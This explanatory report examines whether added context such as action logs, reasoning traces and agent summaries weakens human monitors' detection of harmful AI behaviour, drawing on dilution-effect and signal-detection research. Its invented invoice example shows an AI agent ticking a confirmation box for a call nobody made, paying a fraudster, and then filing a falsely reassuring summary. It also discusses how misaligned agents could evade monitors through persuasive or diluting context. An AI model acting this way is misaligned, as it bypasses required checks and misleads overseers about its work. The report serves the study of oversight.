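# Does more context weaken human monitors' detection of harmful AI behaviour?

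## What monitors are shown, and how extra context could help or harm

Human oversight of AI means people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They measure its success by how much it reduces the frequency or severity of harms. A monitor is the person who reviews the system's behaviour and decides whether to flag it. An AI monitor is an AI program that does the same job.

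Monitors often see more than the output or action they are judging. The rest is context, such as records of earlier steps, the system's visible reasoning, summaries and explanations. Context could help monitors catch more harmful behaviour by making them better informed. But it could also make detection worse, because it mixes the few details that reveal harm with many that don't, and people may handle that mixture badly.

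### One session at five levels of context

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, to pay its suppliers. The agent works through 38 invoices in 64 actions. An email in the inbox, supposedly from a paper supplier, announces a new bank account. Company rules require a member of staff to phone the supplier before anyone changes an account, and the accounting software saves a new number only after someone ticks a box to confirm the call. The agent ticks the box although nobody has called, saves the number and pays €18,400 to a fraudster. Its reasoning includes the line "I can't place calls, but the form needs the box ticked, so I'll tick it."

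| Level of context | What the monitor reads | What it reveals of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | "38 invoices paid, total €212,650" | Nothing |
| Action log: the record of what the agent did, step by step | 64 entries, two of which tick the box and change the account | A weak sign, since suppliers do change banks |
| Reasoning trace: the text the model produces while working towards an action, also called its chain of thought | Several thousand words, mostly about matching amounts to orders | The revealing line |
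| Full transcript: instructions, messages, actions, results and any visible reasoning | About 60 pages | The line, the fraudulent email and the rule about phoning |
| Explanation or summary | "I updated one supplier's details after the required confirmation and paid all invoices due" | Nothing, and it offers false reassurance |

A monitor with only the log could still catch the fraud by remembering that the agent has no telephone. With the trace, the monitor would not need to make that inference. The summary is the shortest text except for the bare output and the easiest to read, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it.

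### Why designers add context

Extra context could help monitors because it may contain the only sign of harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this argument about reasoning traces in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good final answers. That training discourages outputs that display bad intent, but it does not directly supervise the trace, so the intent may still appear there. Misbehaving models have written phrases such as "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their traces. When a task is hard enough that a model needs to write out its steps, some of the relevant reasoning must appear in the trace.

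The same paper also stresses that a trace is an incomplete record, and that it can look innocent while the harmful part of the computation happens inside the model. The paper is written with AI monitors in mind, and there is experimental evidence that traces help them. That evidence may not apply to a person who has fifteen minutes to read sixty pages.

The law pushes towards context as well. The EU's AI Act sets out its oversight rule for high-risk systems in Article 14. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, such systems must reach the organisations that use them in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

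- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

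The article requires that overseers be able to understand the system, but it does not specify how much material they need for this, and it does not require a full transcript or a reasoning trace. The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product safety law. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that pays invoices may well fall outside both groups.

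Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, supports giving human overseers information but also questions whether transparency helps them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes plain-language summaries of a system's logic, or the reasoning for each decision under review, and an interface that "avoids overload". Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes in a list of flawed assumptions the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight, but still holds that operators need relevant information to evaluate a decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is more critical of oversight policies. He surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that they assume people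 can oversee algorithms, although most of the research he reviewed suggested that people cannot do so reliably.

### How context could make a monitor worse

Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into three steps. The relevant cue has to be available, the monitor has to detect it, and the monitor has to interpret it correctly. Extra context can make more cues available. Any harm would occur later, in detection or interpretation, and could come from overload, persuasion, dilution or a general shift in how readily monitors flag behaviour.

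The simplest way extra context could harm detection is overload, where the revealing line is on page 37 and the monitor misses it. Gaube and colleagues list poor interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention among the things that stop people from detecting a cue, and they suggest alerts and prioritisation to manage the volume of information. If overload is the whole problem, highlighting the revealing lines would fix it.

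It would not fix persuasion, where the monitor sees the sign but accepts an innocent account of it. The monitor reads the agent's summary, which mentions a "required confirmation", before the log, so the ticked box looks like proof that someone phoned. The EDPS warns that coherent-looking explanations can make a flawed model seem legitimate, and cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. When the system's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often.

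Dilution is subtler. The monitor notices the line and would have flagged the session on the strength of it, but reads on through sixty careful, ordinary actions and ends up less suspicious. Whether that is a mistake depends on what those actions are worth as evidence. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(detail | harmful session) ÷ P(detail | sound session)

A detail is diagnostic if its ratio is clearly above or below 1, and non-diagnostic if the ratio is about 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after reading a detail are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio. Suppose one session in 200 is harmful, so the odds start at 1 to 199, and an admission of a false confirmation turns up in 40% of harmful sessions and 0.2% of sound ones. The admission's ratio is 200, which raises the odds to 200 to 199, or about even. The monitor then reads that the agent named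 its files neatly, which happens in 90% of sessions of either kind. That ratio is 1, so the odds should not change. If the monitor's suspicion falls anyway, this is the dilution effect, in which non-diagnostic information makes a judgment less extreme than the diagnostic information alone would have made it. Psychologists first demonstrated the effect in experiments unrelated to AI.

A drop in suspicion can also be justified, in which case it is not dilution. If the transcript had contained a clerk's note saying "rang the supplier, new account confirmed", the ratio would have been well below 1 and the monitor would have been right to be less suspicious. Details can also bear on one another, and then their separate ratios do not simply multiply. To show dilution, an experimenter therefore has to establish that the added material is uninformative, which is fairly easy with an invented file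 name and hard with a real transcript.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Extra context could also change how readily a monitor flags sessions. A long, orderly file may look like a sign of good conduct and make the monitor more lenient towards every session. Or the file may contain so many small oddities that every session looks suspicious. In either case, the monitor may still distinguish bad sessions from sound ones as well as before, but miss more of the bad ones or flag more of the sound ones.

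Signal detection theory, a framework for judgments from uncertain evidence, separates the two. Flagging a bad case is a hit, passing a bad case is a miss, and flagging a sound case is a false alarm. Let H be the share of bad cases that the monitor flags and F the share of sound cases. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the monitor tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion c measures how much evidence the monitor requires before flagging, and a higher value means fewer flags. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the methods for calculating such measures. These formulas assume that the evidence from bad and from sound cases follows two normal curves of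 equal spread.

Suppose a monitor reviews 100 harmful and 100 sound sessions with the action log alone, and then two different kinds of added context each bring accuracy down from 84% to 69%:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action log alone | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| With context A | 69 | 31 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| With context B | 39 | 61 | 1 | 69% | 2.0 | 1.3 |

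Context A has halved the monitor's sensitivity. Context B has not changed it, but the monitor now needs far more evidence before raising a flag and misses 61 harmful sessions. Telling that monitor to flag on less evidence could restore the lost accuracy. This would not help with context A, because extra flags would add false alarms as well as hits. Accuracy is even less informative when harm is rare. If one session in 200 is harmful, a monitor who never flags is right 99.5% of the time.

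Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* when they compared language models on a test of when to call a software tool. Two models scored almost the same, 0.65 and 0.64, although one seldom called the tool even when it should have and the other called it most of the time. The researchers also point out that the criterion on such tests depends on the mix of examples, so values of c from different tests cannot be compared directly.

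Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found this kind of shift in people in an online experiment with 290 participants. In each trial, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, while others had help from an AI model that was right 70% of the time, presented in one of several formats. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with working alone, it fell by 0.19 when participants saw only a recommendation and by 0.34 when they also saw an explanation. It did not change significantly when they could explore evidence but saw no recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task had higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion.

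With 20 trials per person, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of sensitivity. A hit meant spotting a theme, not catching the AI in a mistake, so the lower criterion made people readier to say a theme was present. The result carries over to monitoring in one respect: the way an AI system presents its material can shift the criterion without changing accuracy. It does not show whether explanations make monitors flag more or less often.

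The two measures also don't identify the cause of a change. Overload and dilution can both lower d′. A persuasive summary may lower d′ if it reassures monitors mainly about bad cases, or raise c if it reassures them about every case. To tell overload from dilution, an experimenter has to find out whether the monitors noticed the line.

### Catching errors and catching harm

Most of the relevant experiments measure whether people catch errors, which are not the same as harm. The agent in the invented session added up every invoice correctly, so a monitor checking its arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Conversely, an error such as a misspelt street name in a supplier's record may hurt nobody.

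Errors are also easier to score. An experimenter must know which cases are bad to count hits and false alarms, and a sum or a diagnosis can usually be checked against a known answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat inaccurate and unfair outputs as separate things to detect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses their example of a hiring system that selects 30% of the female candidates and 40% of the male ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is numerical evidence of unfairness, but the overseer or a supervisor will often have to decide whether the output is actually unfair. With ten women and ten men, the gap is one person. Two monitors could disagree about such a case without either having missed anything, and then H and F are not well defined.

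Harmful behaviour, unlike an ordinary error, may be deliberately concealed. Korbak and colleagues suggest that most of the risk may lie in cases where a human attacker or a misaligned agent is trying to evade monitoring. Such an agent also writes much of the context, including the reasoning, explanation and summary, so persuasion could be a bigger problem for detecting harm than any experiment on honest mistakes would suggest. But some harm is easier to recognise than most errors. Anyone who reads that the agent ticked a box for a call nobody made can see what is wrong without accounting training, whereas a professional might miss a subtle mistake in a tax calculation.

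## The first dilution experiments and what explains them

Most research on the dilution effect goes back to two studies of predictions about strangers. In *The dilution effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley gave people facts relevant to a prediction, mixed in irrelevant ones, and found that the predictions moved towards the middle of the scale. Zukier reported the same pattern a year later. An experiment with coloured beads had already shown the effect in 1975. Later researchers found it with faces, consumer products and court testimony, but they still disagree about its cause.

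The remedy for dilution in monitors depends on its cause. If dilution happens because monitors assume that everything on the screen must be relevant, a sentence telling them otherwise might be enough, but it would do little if dilution comes from the way people combine evidence.

### Predicting a student's grades

The best-known task is to predict a student's grade point average (GPA), his average mark on the American scale, which ends at 4.0. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) summarises the results of the 1981 and 1982 studies. People who knew only how many hours a week the student studied, either 3 or 31, drew strong conclusions about his grades. When they also learned irrelevant facts about him, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions became more moderate, "sometimes dramatically".

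This looks like a mistake only if the planted facts really are irrelevant. Nisbett and colleagues relied on pretest subjects to decide that. Tetlock and Boettger modelled their own screening on the 1981 procedure and describe it in detail. They had 45 students rate 50 facts about a person, marking whether each fact, taken by itself, suggested a very high GPA (plus), suggested a very low one (minus) or was of no value (zero). A fact counted as non-diagnostic only if at least 80% of the raters gave it a zero. The facts that passed included the student's reputation for honesty and his playing tennis or racquetball three or four times a month. The students also rated 54 facts for a second task, judging whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser. For that task, an IQ of 110 and a back injury from skiing were rated neutral.

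Neutral facts might be informative as a set even if each is uninformative alone. To check this, Tetlock and Boettger followed Zukier in showing the whole set to 15 people, who still saw it as pointing to neither high nor low grades. Another possibility was that a fact such as playing tennis suggests an average student, which would be a good reason to predict average grades. Ratings from a separate group of 40 people ruled this out, as more than 80% called each neutral fact uninformative rather than a sign of an average student.

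The screening establishes only what people believe about the facts, since nobody checked whether students with more plants get different grades. The experiments show that people are inconsistent, because they call a fact worthless and then make a different prediction when it is included. They don't show which prediction is closer to the truth, because the student is invented and has no real GPA.

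### Shanteau's beads

Shanteau's 1975 bead experiment does have a right answer. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes the set-up. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held 30% white and 70% red. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes without telling participants which, and put each bead back before drawing the next. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the box was the mostly white one.

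If both boxes are equally likely at the start, the odds begin at 1. A white bead has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, in favour of the mostly white box, and a red bead has a ratio of 3/7. Two white beads therefore bring the odds to 49/9, a probability of 49/58, or 84.5%. One white and one red bead have a combined ratio of 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, so a mixed pair should leave the odds unchanged.

| Beads drawn so far | Odds for the mostly white box | Probability by Bayes' rule | Mean judgment |
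|---|---|---|---|
| WW | (7/3)² = 5.44 | 84.5% | 69.3% |
| WWWR | (7/3)³ × (3/7) = 5.44 | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| WWWRWR | (7/3)⁴ × (3/7)² = 5.44 | 84.5% | 60.6% |

Participants' first estimates were too cautious, about 15 points below the correct figure. Their estimates then fell another 8.7 points after four more beads that together gave no net evidence, so in this task the weaker judgment was clearly worse. The correct figure under Bayes' rule depends only on how many more white beads than red have appeared, which is two in every row. Participants may have been responding to the share of white beads, which falls from 100% to 75% and then to 67%.

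### Averaging the evidence

A simple explanation for the falling estimates is that people average pieces of evidence when they should be accumulating them. In its general form, the averaging model is

judgment = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each s is the judgment that one piece of information would produce on its own, and each w is the weight the person gives it. A neutral fact has a value in the middle of the scale. Under Bayes' rule it drops out, but in an average it pulls the result towards the middle unless its weight is zero.

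Suppose a monitor reads that an agent confirmed a phone call nobody made. On its own, this fact produces a suspicion of 90 out of 100, and it has a weight of 4. The monitor also reads twelve neutral facts, such as tidy file names, each with a value of 50 and a weight of 1. The monitor's suspicion is then the weighted average, (4 × 90 + 12 × 50) ÷ (4 + 12) = 60.

| Neutral facts read | Suspicion by averaging | Suspicion by Bayes' rule |
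|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 70 | 90 |
| 12 | 60 | 90 |
| 36 | 54 | 90 |

A monitor who flags anything above 65 would flag this session after four neutral facts and pass it after twelve.

Averaging also means that weak evidence of harm can reduce suspicion. If the monitor sees one more fact that would produce a suspicion of 60 by itself, the average falls from 90 to 84. If the two signs are independent and the monitor started from even odds, Bayes' rule would raise suspicion to about 93. Hotaling and colleagues adapt a courtroom example of this from McKenzie, Lee and Chen. One witness is confident that she saw the defendant rob a bank, and another says only that the robber was a man of the defendant's height and race. The vaguer testimony rules out many other suspects, so it should strengthen the case, but people usually judge the defendant less likely to be guilty after hearing it.

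The model can reproduce Shanteau's numbers quite closely. Participants judged the opening pair of white beads to be worth 69.3. If each mixed pair has a value of 50 and 0.4 times the opening pair's weight, the averages after one and two mixed pairs are 63.8 and 60.7, against the observed 64.0 and 60.6. This is weak support for the model, though, because the 0.4 weight was adjusted to fit just two observations.

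Hotaling and colleagues tested averaging more stringently, using faces. They blended photographs of two men and asked 19 students which man each blend resembled more. The top and bottom halves of a face could each contain weak, medium or strong evidence for one of the men. The researchers aligned the halves normally in some trials and shifted them apart sideways in others. They then compared accuracy on the whole face with accuracy on its stronger half alone. Adding the other half raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average when the face was intact and lowered it by 1.9 points when it was split. The loss was clearest when a split face combined a strong half with a weak one.

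These effects are small, but students lost accuracy and not just confidence. Pure averaging can't explain all the results, because students did better with two weak halves than with one. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*, an earlier report on the face task, point out that the average of two equally weak pieces of evidence is no stronger than either. They propose a mixed model in which the visual system sometimes takes in the whole face at once and combines the halves properly, and attention sometimes switches back and forth between them, which amounts to averaging. If one half favours the right answer with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.75, switching gives 0.65, while proper combination gives about 0.8.

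Dilution was larger when people answered more slowly and when the faces were split, and the researchers take both as signs of deliberate processing. Reading a transcript is also slow and deliberate, and its evidence may be many pages apart. If the comparison holds, monitoring is closer to the split-face condition, although recognising faces is a very practised skill and may be a special case.

Kohl, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, also found a loss of sensitivity. Their 47 participants watched a flickering grid and judged whether it held more blue or more orange pixels. White pixels had no bearing on the answer. As their share of the grid rose from zero to half, high-confidence answers fell from about 60% to about 30%, and d′ fell as well. This happened even when the number of coloured pixels stayed the same and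 the white ones made the grid bigger.

Kohl and colleagues were testing a model in which people keep a separate tally of evidence that favours neither side. The more this tally grows, the less confident they are, and if it reaches its limit before the other tallies do, they guess. But the researchers say they cannot rule out that the white pixels also made the colours harder to pick out, which would make the result closer to overload than to dilution.

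### Resemblance to a type

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley explained dilution differently, using Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 argument that people predict by representativeness, choosing the outcome that most resembles the evidence. Tetlock and Boettger explain that this produces dilution because resemblance grows with the features that a person and an outcome share, and shrinks with the features that only one of them has. Someone who studies 3 hours a week resembles a student with poor grades. If that person also plays tennis and keeps plants, the resemblance is weaker, because people don't associate those features with poor grades.

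The account fits descriptions of people better than it fits beads. A sample that is two-thirds white looks more like a box of 70% white beads than an all-white sample does. Under the simplest reading of the account, Shanteau's participants should therefore have become more confident as they saw the mixed pairs.

Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, accept that resemblance matters. They argue from two experiments that neutral facts change a prediction by changing how typical the person seems of a category. The facts that Nisbett and colleagues used happened to make their people seem less typical, which weakened the predictions. This complicates the original finding, because neutral facts that suit the category can strengthen a prediction, and others can leave it unchanged.

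Adding non-diagnostic material to a record could therefore make a monitor either more suspicious or more lenient. Suppose that harmful and harmless agents are equally likely to open many files in quick succession. This behaviour is then non-diagnostic, but it may match a monitor's picture of a data thief and make a weak sign of theft seem stronger. Polite messages and tidy notes would make the same sign seem weaker to that monitor.

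The kind of irrelevant fact also matters in another way. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, studied how strongly people's attitudes to a political party predicted their intention to vote for one of its candidates. Uninformative details about the candidate weakened the link, especially when they were of a type that is usually informative. In an action log, an ordinary request to an outside website might therefore dilute the evidence of harm more than an ordinary file name would, because such requests are often worth checking.

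The experiments closest to judgments of harm concern moral character. In four studies reported in *The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025), 2,535 participants evaluated people described as morally good or morally bad. Irrelevant details made the evaluations less extreme in both cases, and the effect was more robust for the bad actors. The researchers found that this was not because the details made wrongdoers seem more human and so easier to forgive. Rating how bad someone is differs from a monitor's task of deciding whether anything bad has happened. Still, if irrelevant details also soften judgments of AI agents, a monitor who has found the incriminating line could treat it as less serious after reading the rest.

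### Assuming that everything shown is relevant

Dilution may also arise because participants apply a norm of ordinary conversation, that people mention things because they matter. A participant who reads that a student keeps plants may conclude that the experimenter included this detail for a reason, and try to use it. On this view, dilution occurs because the experiment has misled people about what counts as evidence, not because they are bad at combining it.

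*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (Igou and Bless, 2005) tested this with judgments of a product. Participants read favourable or unfavourable information about it, with or without irrelevant additions. To cast doubt on the normal rule of relevance, the researchers told half of the participants beforehand that some of what they would read might not be relevant to their task. The additions weakened the effect of the useful information as usual for the other participants, but not for those who had been warned.

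Kemmelmeier disputed the conversational account in 2007. He argued that dilution is as common outside the laboratory as inside it, often in situations where no one has supplied the irrelevant facts. Auditors also show dilution, even though they have to assume that the company they audit may be deceiving them. The bead task raises a similar doubt, because participants who believe that beads come out of a box at random have no reason to think someone chose the red ones to make a point.

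Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to remove the experimenter as the apparent source of the information. Their participants read a shortened account of a real criminal case in Paris, in which a man was accused of an assault that led to the victim's death. They estimated the probability that he had committed it, read more statements, and estimated it again. The diagnostic statement was that he had repeatedly threatened the victim, and the non-diagnostic one was that he walked with long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes. Some participants read these statements as additional information without a source, and others as testimony from named witnesses.

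In the first study, with 185 participants, the threats alone raised the estimate by 9.3 points without witnesses and by 7.4 points with them. When the strides and clothes followed the threats, the estimate rose by only 4.8 points without witnesses and fell by 1.4 points with them. The researchers conclude that dilution does not depend on whether the experimenter appears to endorse the facts.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. In the version without witnesses, the two groups ended up with almost the same estimate, 69.9 and 69.2. Their estimates changed by different amounts because their initial estimates, made before they read any of the statements, were different. A courtroom also doesn't remove the rule of relevance, since somebody has to call a witness, and a juror may well wonder why.

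The witnesses' reliability also mattered. In the first study the irrelevant testimony always came from an unreliable witness, so Madsen and colleagues varied this in a second study, in which 100 participants estimated how convinced a juror would be. When a reliable witness reported the threats and an unreliable one described the clothes, the estimate dropped from 71.6 for the threats alone to 63.8 for both. With the roles swapped, the estimate did not drop significantly. But the threats, now reported by the unreliable witness, had already made the defendant look less guilty than before, so there was little to dilute.

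### Looking for confirmation

Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, also studied products. They found that obviously irrelevant information weakened people's belief that a product would deliver a particular benefit, even after those people had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. These results are hard to reconcile with a purely conversational account.

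They attribute this to a one-sided search. A shopper who wants to know whether a product delivers the benefit looks for signs that it does, and classes everything else as not confirming it. Irrelevant facts are therefore grouped with unfavourable ones and count against the product.

This may contradict Igou and Bless less than it seems to. A general warning before reading might make people more selective about what they absorb, whereas admitting that a fact is irrelevant may not undo an impression it has already helped form. That would be a reason to give monitors instructions at the start rather than a reminder beside the flag button, though neither experiment tested those alternatives directly.

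The confirmation account also implies that the question's wording matters. A monitor who asks "Is this agent stealing data?" would search for signs of theft and count sixty ordinary actions as failures to find any, so suspicion would fall. A monitor who asks "Did this agent follow the rules?" would search for signs of compliance, and actions that show neither compliance nor a breach would weaken the belief that the agent followed them. The averaging model doesn't predict this difference unless the wording changes the values or weights that people give to the facts.

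### When a weaker judgment is reasonable

All of these explanations treat the judgment made from the diagnostic fact alone as correct and the weaker judgment as distorted. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) found the reverse. Its five experiments used a task with objectively correct answers, so the researchers could check each judgment separately. The dilution effect appeared as expected, but people were fairly accurate when they judged diagnostic and non-diagnostic evidence together, and they overestimated the diagnostic evidence when they saw it alone. The researchers' best explanation is that people fill in missing information in a biased way.

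This is the opposite of what happened with the beads, where the first judgment was already too low. Whether the earlier or later judgment is mistaken evidently depends on the task, so a fall in confidence alone does not show that extra material made the judgment worse. An alert that displays a single damning line gives a monitor the equivalent of diagnostic evidence alone. The monitor may imagine a session full of similar lines, and the full transcript would then correct an exaggerated suspicion.

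A full transcript can also justify less suspicion if it contains no further signs of harm. In the invented session with the unmade phone call, the agent's admission brought the probability of harm to about a half. Suppose that, among sessions with such an admission, 70% of harmful ones and 2% of sound ones contain a second clear sign of harm. If the monitor reads everything and finds no second sign, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.31, and the probability of harm falls to just under a quarter. Each ordinary action in the transcript is weak evidence by itself, but together they justify this fall, so only a larger one would count as dilution.

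Who chose the material matters as well. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied cases in which weak evidence for a conclusion makes people believe it less. In their game, two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. Each contestant may show the judge one stick. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the five sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides that they average less.

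Suppose the contestant who wants a high average shows a 6-inch stick. At face value, this supports the claim because the stick is longer than 5 inches. But a contestant who always shows the best evidence would have shown a longer stick if there had been one, so the other four are at most 6 inches. If every length from 1 to 6 inches is equally likely for them, the expected average of all five is about 4 inches, so the judge is right to become more doubtful.

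The 723 participants first said which stick they thought each contestant would show, and then acted as the judge. The 485 who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence gave a mean rating of 34.7 after seeing weak evidence, on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the weak evidence had backfired. The other 238, who did not expect this, gave a mean rating of 50.1 after seeing weak evidence. This pattern is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' model of a rational listener, but they measured participants' expectations rather than manipulating them, so some other difference between the groups, such as attentiveness, could be partly responsible.

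### Unsorted records and selected ones

A raw action log contains everything the agent did, in order, while an excerpt, a summary or a set of highlights contains only what a person or program chose to include. The explanations make different predictions for the two.

| Explanation | Unsorted record | Selected material |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Suspicion falls as neutral entries accumulate | Less dilution if the selection drops neutral entries, otherwise no change |
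| Resemblance and typicality | Suspicion falls or rises, depending on whether the entries fit the monitor's picture of a harmful agent | The selector can push suspicion either way with details that prove nothing |
| Conversational relevance | Little dilution if the monitor knows that nobody chose the entries | More dilution, because each entry seems to be there for a reason |
| Search for confirmation | Neutral entries count against whatever the monitor is trying to confirm | The same, for any neutral entries that remain |
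| Reasoning about the selector | A weak sign of harm counts at face value | A weak sign from someone hunting for harm lowers suspicion, and weak reassurance from someone defending the agent raises it |
| Filling in missing evidence | The full record corrects a guess about the rest | A damning excerpt produces too much suspicion |

No single explanation covers all the experiments. Averaging, or something like it, is the most plausible cause in those with beads and pixels, which have no personality to judge as typical and aren't presented as remarks in a conversation. With descriptions of people and products, typicality and assumptions about relevance clearly make a difference. A transcript of an AI agent resembles both kinds of material, because it is a long series of small events and also shows what the agent is like.

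A simple experiment could test whether dilution in monitors comes from averaging or from conversational relevance, which is the most useful distinction to test. Two groups would read the same log, one told beforehand that a program recorded every action automatically and the other told that an investigator selected the entries. If the extra entries weaken suspicion only in the second group, a label explaining where the log comes from would solve much of the problem. If they weaken it equally in both groups, the label would not help, and it would make more sense to separate the suspicious entries from the rest or to have monitors record their suspicion before they read on.

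Selecting what a monitor sees is risky when the agent under review makes the selection. Monitors can protect themselves by reasoning about who selected the evidence, but only if they know who that was. A monitor who mistakes an agent's summary for a neutral extract from the log will take weak reassuring evidence at face value, when they should ask why the agent had nothing stronger to offer.

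## Accountable judges, auditors, jurors and interviewers

Most participants in the first dilution experiments made predictions about invented people and did not have to defend their answers. A monitor who passes a harmful session may have to explain the decision to a manager or a regulator. Monitors also know that their job is to find wrongdoing, and they may have professional training. Any of these differences could protect them from dilution. Psychologists have tested the effect of accountability on students, and accounting researchers have run similar experiments with auditors, who check companies' accounts and assess the risk that someone has falsified them.

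### Why accountable students diluted more

In 1989 Tetlock and Boettger gave their screened facts to 160 students. Each predicted the GPA of a student called Robert and rated how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser. Before showing them any evidence, the experimenters assured half the students that their answers would be confidential, even from the experimenter. They told the other half that researchers would interview them afterwards about the information they had used, and asked them to sign a form allowing a recording.

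All the students read diagnostic facts. In these, Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and David either had violent sadomasochistic fantasies and a serious drinking problem, or wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. One group read nothing else. A second group also read neutral facts, such as that Robert was cheerful and had never dated anyone for longer than two months, or that David liked to tell jokes. The other two groups read further diagnostic facts, which either contradicted or supported the first ones.

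The instructions said the information might or might not be useful. Students who found it useless were supposed to give a neutral answer: a GPA of 3.0 for Robert and the midpoint of an 11-point scale for David. The table shows how far the average judgment was from that neutral answer.

| Facts the students read | Robert, not accountable | Robert, accountable | David, not accountable | David, accountable |
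|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Plus neutral facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Plus contradicting facts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Plus supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Neutral facts brought the unaccountable students 45% closer to the neutral answer for Robert and 38% closer for David. They brought the accountable students 82% closer in both tasks.

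Accountable students took more notice of every fact, without getting better at telling which ones mattered. They ended up almost as close to the average after reading about Robert's cheerfulness and love life as after reading facts that contradicted his study hours. Avoiding answers that were hard to defend doesn't explain this, because it would have made their judgments milder in every row, but with supporting facts they gave stronger ones.

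The students had five minutes to write down their thoughts before answering, and their notes show how the neutral facts came to affect their predictions. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and expected that to hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial, and a third that someone who played sports had plenty of energy for studying. Accountable students wrote more complex notes, considering more interpretations and connecting them. But when Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity, the correlation between accountability and milder GPA predictions shrank only from −0.36 to −0.21, so complex thinking is probably just part of the cause.

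Tetlock and Boettger also considered a more charitable explanation, that the students were following the conversational rule that whatever people are told should be relevant. A student who expects an interview about the evidence has more reason to find a use for all of it. Tetlock and Boettger predicted that a fact nobody could connect to Robert's grades, such as methane storms on Jupiter, would not cause dilution. In 1996, they and Jennifer Lerner ran an experiment that varied both accountability and whether the conversational rule applied, and found some support for both explanations.

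The effect of accountability depends on the circumstances. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, reviewed research in which it reduced bias, had no effect or made matters worse. In one of Tetlock's earlier experiments, accountability stopped people judging a legal case from giving too much weight to the evidence they read first. Having to justify a decision should therefore help a monitor whose file contains many useful clues. It is riskier when the file has one revealing line among pages of routine work, because the monitor may try to find meaning in the routine work too.

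### Auditors looking for fraud

An auditor assessing fraud risk is in a similar position to a monitor. The client may be hiding something, most of the file is ordinary, and some of it comes from the people under suspicion.

Hackenbrack (1992) ran the first audit experiment on dilution, reported in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*. Perry (2015) describes the method in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*. Auditors, who averaged no more than three and a half years' experience, read about a company and an event that raised or lowered its risk of fraud, along with work papers from the following months that had no bearing on fraud. They then estimated how much the risk had changed. In a separate task, they rated diagnostic events without the irrelevant papers. They estimated a smaller change when the irrelevant papers were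 included.

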